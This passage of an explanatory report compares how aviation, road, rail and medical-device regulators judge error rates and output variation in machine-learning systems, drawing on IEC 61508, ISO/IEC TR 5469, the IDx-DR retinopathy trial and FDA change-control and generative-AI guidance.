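| Average share of each signal's area not covered | About 1.6 times |

The boxes in the first row were too large to be useful. Those in the last row were a reasonable size, but a box that covers 90% of a signal might leave out the red lamp. Engineers therefore have to base the error definition on the hazard, before they see which definition gives boxes of a convenient size.

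A 10% allowance is also far more than a railway would accept in a safety function. The images came from only 41 lines, so if errors depend mainly on the line, the test has the same weakness as a landing-aid test on a few runways.

Another approach leaves the network outside the safety argument. The French company CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a network that outputs an answer, such as "the track is clear", and an independent controller that checks it against rules about the track's shape and gauge. CLEARSY, which has a commercial interest in the method, says that safety then depends only on the controller. This is plausible for errors the rules can catch, such as rails that are not parallel. But if the network fails to detect a fallen branch, a controller that checks only the rails' geometry may well accept the result.

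### General functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and the basis for ISO 26262 and the railway standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the second edition in 2010. For equipment in continuous use, safety integrity level (SIL) 4 corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, and SIL 1 to a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The standard's software part does not recommend AI for correcting faults at SIL 2 or above. An assessor checks compliance and must be more independent of the developers at higher SILs.

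A joint technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses how to apply this framework to AI. It sorts uses of AI by what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network applies the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network reports that a sensor looks faulty |
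| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the system, with or without automatic decisions | A language model drafts test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network steers, and a conventional limiter intervenes |
| D | Separated well enough to have no effect | A network recommends music |

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. They cannot fully do this for Class II, but they can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, they cannot identify those properties and methods either. A small network with a few well-understood inputs might be in Class I or II, and a general-purpose language model might be in Class III for many tasks.

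Repeatability does not determine the class. A language model could be in Class III even if its outputs are repeatable, and a network with a small random shift could be in Class II if engineers can prove that the shift is bounded.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It was still current in August 2026. A successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on the examples part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, when it was still a committee draft.

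### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic programs before companies may sell them. It is used to reviewing products that are sometimes wrong, such as blood tests, which miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the agency recommended reporting both with confidence intervals.

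In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It was the first authorised device to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the images. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in 12 months.

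Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and analysed the results of 819.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Goal set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |

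The interval for sensitivity is wider because only 198 of the 819 participants had the disease. It extends below the 85% goal, so the trial does not rule out a true sensitivity slightly under that figure. An aviation authority that applied the zero-failure rule would require the whole interval to meet the limit.

If 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease, the program will find about 87 of the cases, miss 13, and refer about 84 healthy people. Roughly half of the referrals are unnecessary, and about 1.6% of the negative results are wrong. These figures, like the landing aid's failure rate, depend on where people use the device. In a clinic where the disease is more common, a larger share of the negative results will be wrong, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

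When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it wrote a regulation for that type of software. Manufacturers have to give a confidence interval for each performance measure, and they must not treat several images of one patient as independent without good reason. They also have to measure how performance varies with the operator and the camera, but they don't have to eliminate that variation, as they would under a strict repeatability rule.

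### Change control plans

A manufacturer that retrains its network normally has to consider a new submission to the FDA. Since the law changed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. A plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

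For example, the maker of a retinal program might want to support a new camera. The protocol could call for retraining with images from that camera, then testing on 500 patients whose images were not used in training. The manufacturer could release the update without another submission only if the lower limits for sensitivity and specificity stayed above stated values. The plan would not cover an update to detect a different disease.

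Under the plan, the manufacturer still needs new evidence for each retrained version, but it judges that evidence itself, using criteria the FDA has already accepted. This works only if the protocol also limits how many retrained versions the manufacturer may test on the same patients. Aviation has no equally general arrangement for retrained networks.

### Generative medical devices

Sensitivity and specificity work well for devices that give a yes-or-no result. A generative model that writes a radiology report can describe the same scan in different words each time, and several versions may be correct. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which differences count as failures, such as leaving out a fracture.

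In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. The agency asked the public whether its recommendations adequately covered emerging technology such as generative AI, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled. In November 2025, its advisory committee on digital health discussed generative devices for mental health. The agency had not authorised any such device, and the committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating adults with depression. Neither the draft nor the meeting produced a numerical limit on how much outputs may vary between runs.

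Some generative software may never need FDA authorisation. US law excludes certain decision-support programs from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and the FDA revised its guidance on these programs in January 2026. The exclusion does not apply to software that analyses medical images. A language model that summarises treatment guidelines might qualify. Its advice could then vary from run to run without the FDA measuring its error rate, and patient safety would depend on whether busy doctors check the reasoning behind the advice.

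### Why the sectors differ

| Sector | Is repeatability required? | Is a statistical bound accepted? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Not by name, but conventional testing relies on it | Yes for automatic landing; guidance for machine learning is still developing | EASA or the FAA |
| Road | No general rule | Yes, as part of a safety argument | An approval authority in the EU; the manufacturer in the US |
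| Rail | No general rule | No agreed method for machine learning at SIL 1 to 4 | An assessor and the national authority |
| Medical devices | No general rule; manufacturers may have to measure variation | Yes, with confidence intervals | The FDA in the US |

Severity explains part of the difference. European railway rules, like aviation's, set a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for technical failures that could kill many people. IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, but for most patients a wrong result causes a delay and is not fatal, and the next test, a year later, may find the disease. Repeating the test helps less if a lasting feature of the patient's eye caused the error, because the program may make the same mistake again.

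The EU's indicative road target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is numerically the same as aviation's hourly limit on catastrophic failures from all of an aircraft's systems combined. The aviation limit is stricter, because one such failure may kill everyone on board. Each failure condition is also allowed only about a hundredth of that total, so the maker of a single aircraft component has to show a much lower failure rate.

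The amount of data determines which bounds a developer can demonstrate. A trial with 198 diseased patients is enough to measure a sensitivity near 87% to within about five percentage points. Car manufacturers need millions of hours of driving, but their customers drive that much. Railway developers have high targets and comparatively little data. Andéol and colleagues had to build their dataset from videos a train enthusiast had posted online.

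The time available for a human check also differs. A doctor can order another test before treating a patient. A driver at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds, and a train driver who overlooks a signal may be unable to stop in time. Human checks do not fully explain the FDA's attitude, though, since no clinician has to review IDx-DR's negative results. The agency accepted a measured error rate for that device because many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. An airliner without a camera-based landing aid still has two pilots and its existing landing systems, so a new aid has to meet a higher standard before it makes passengers safer.
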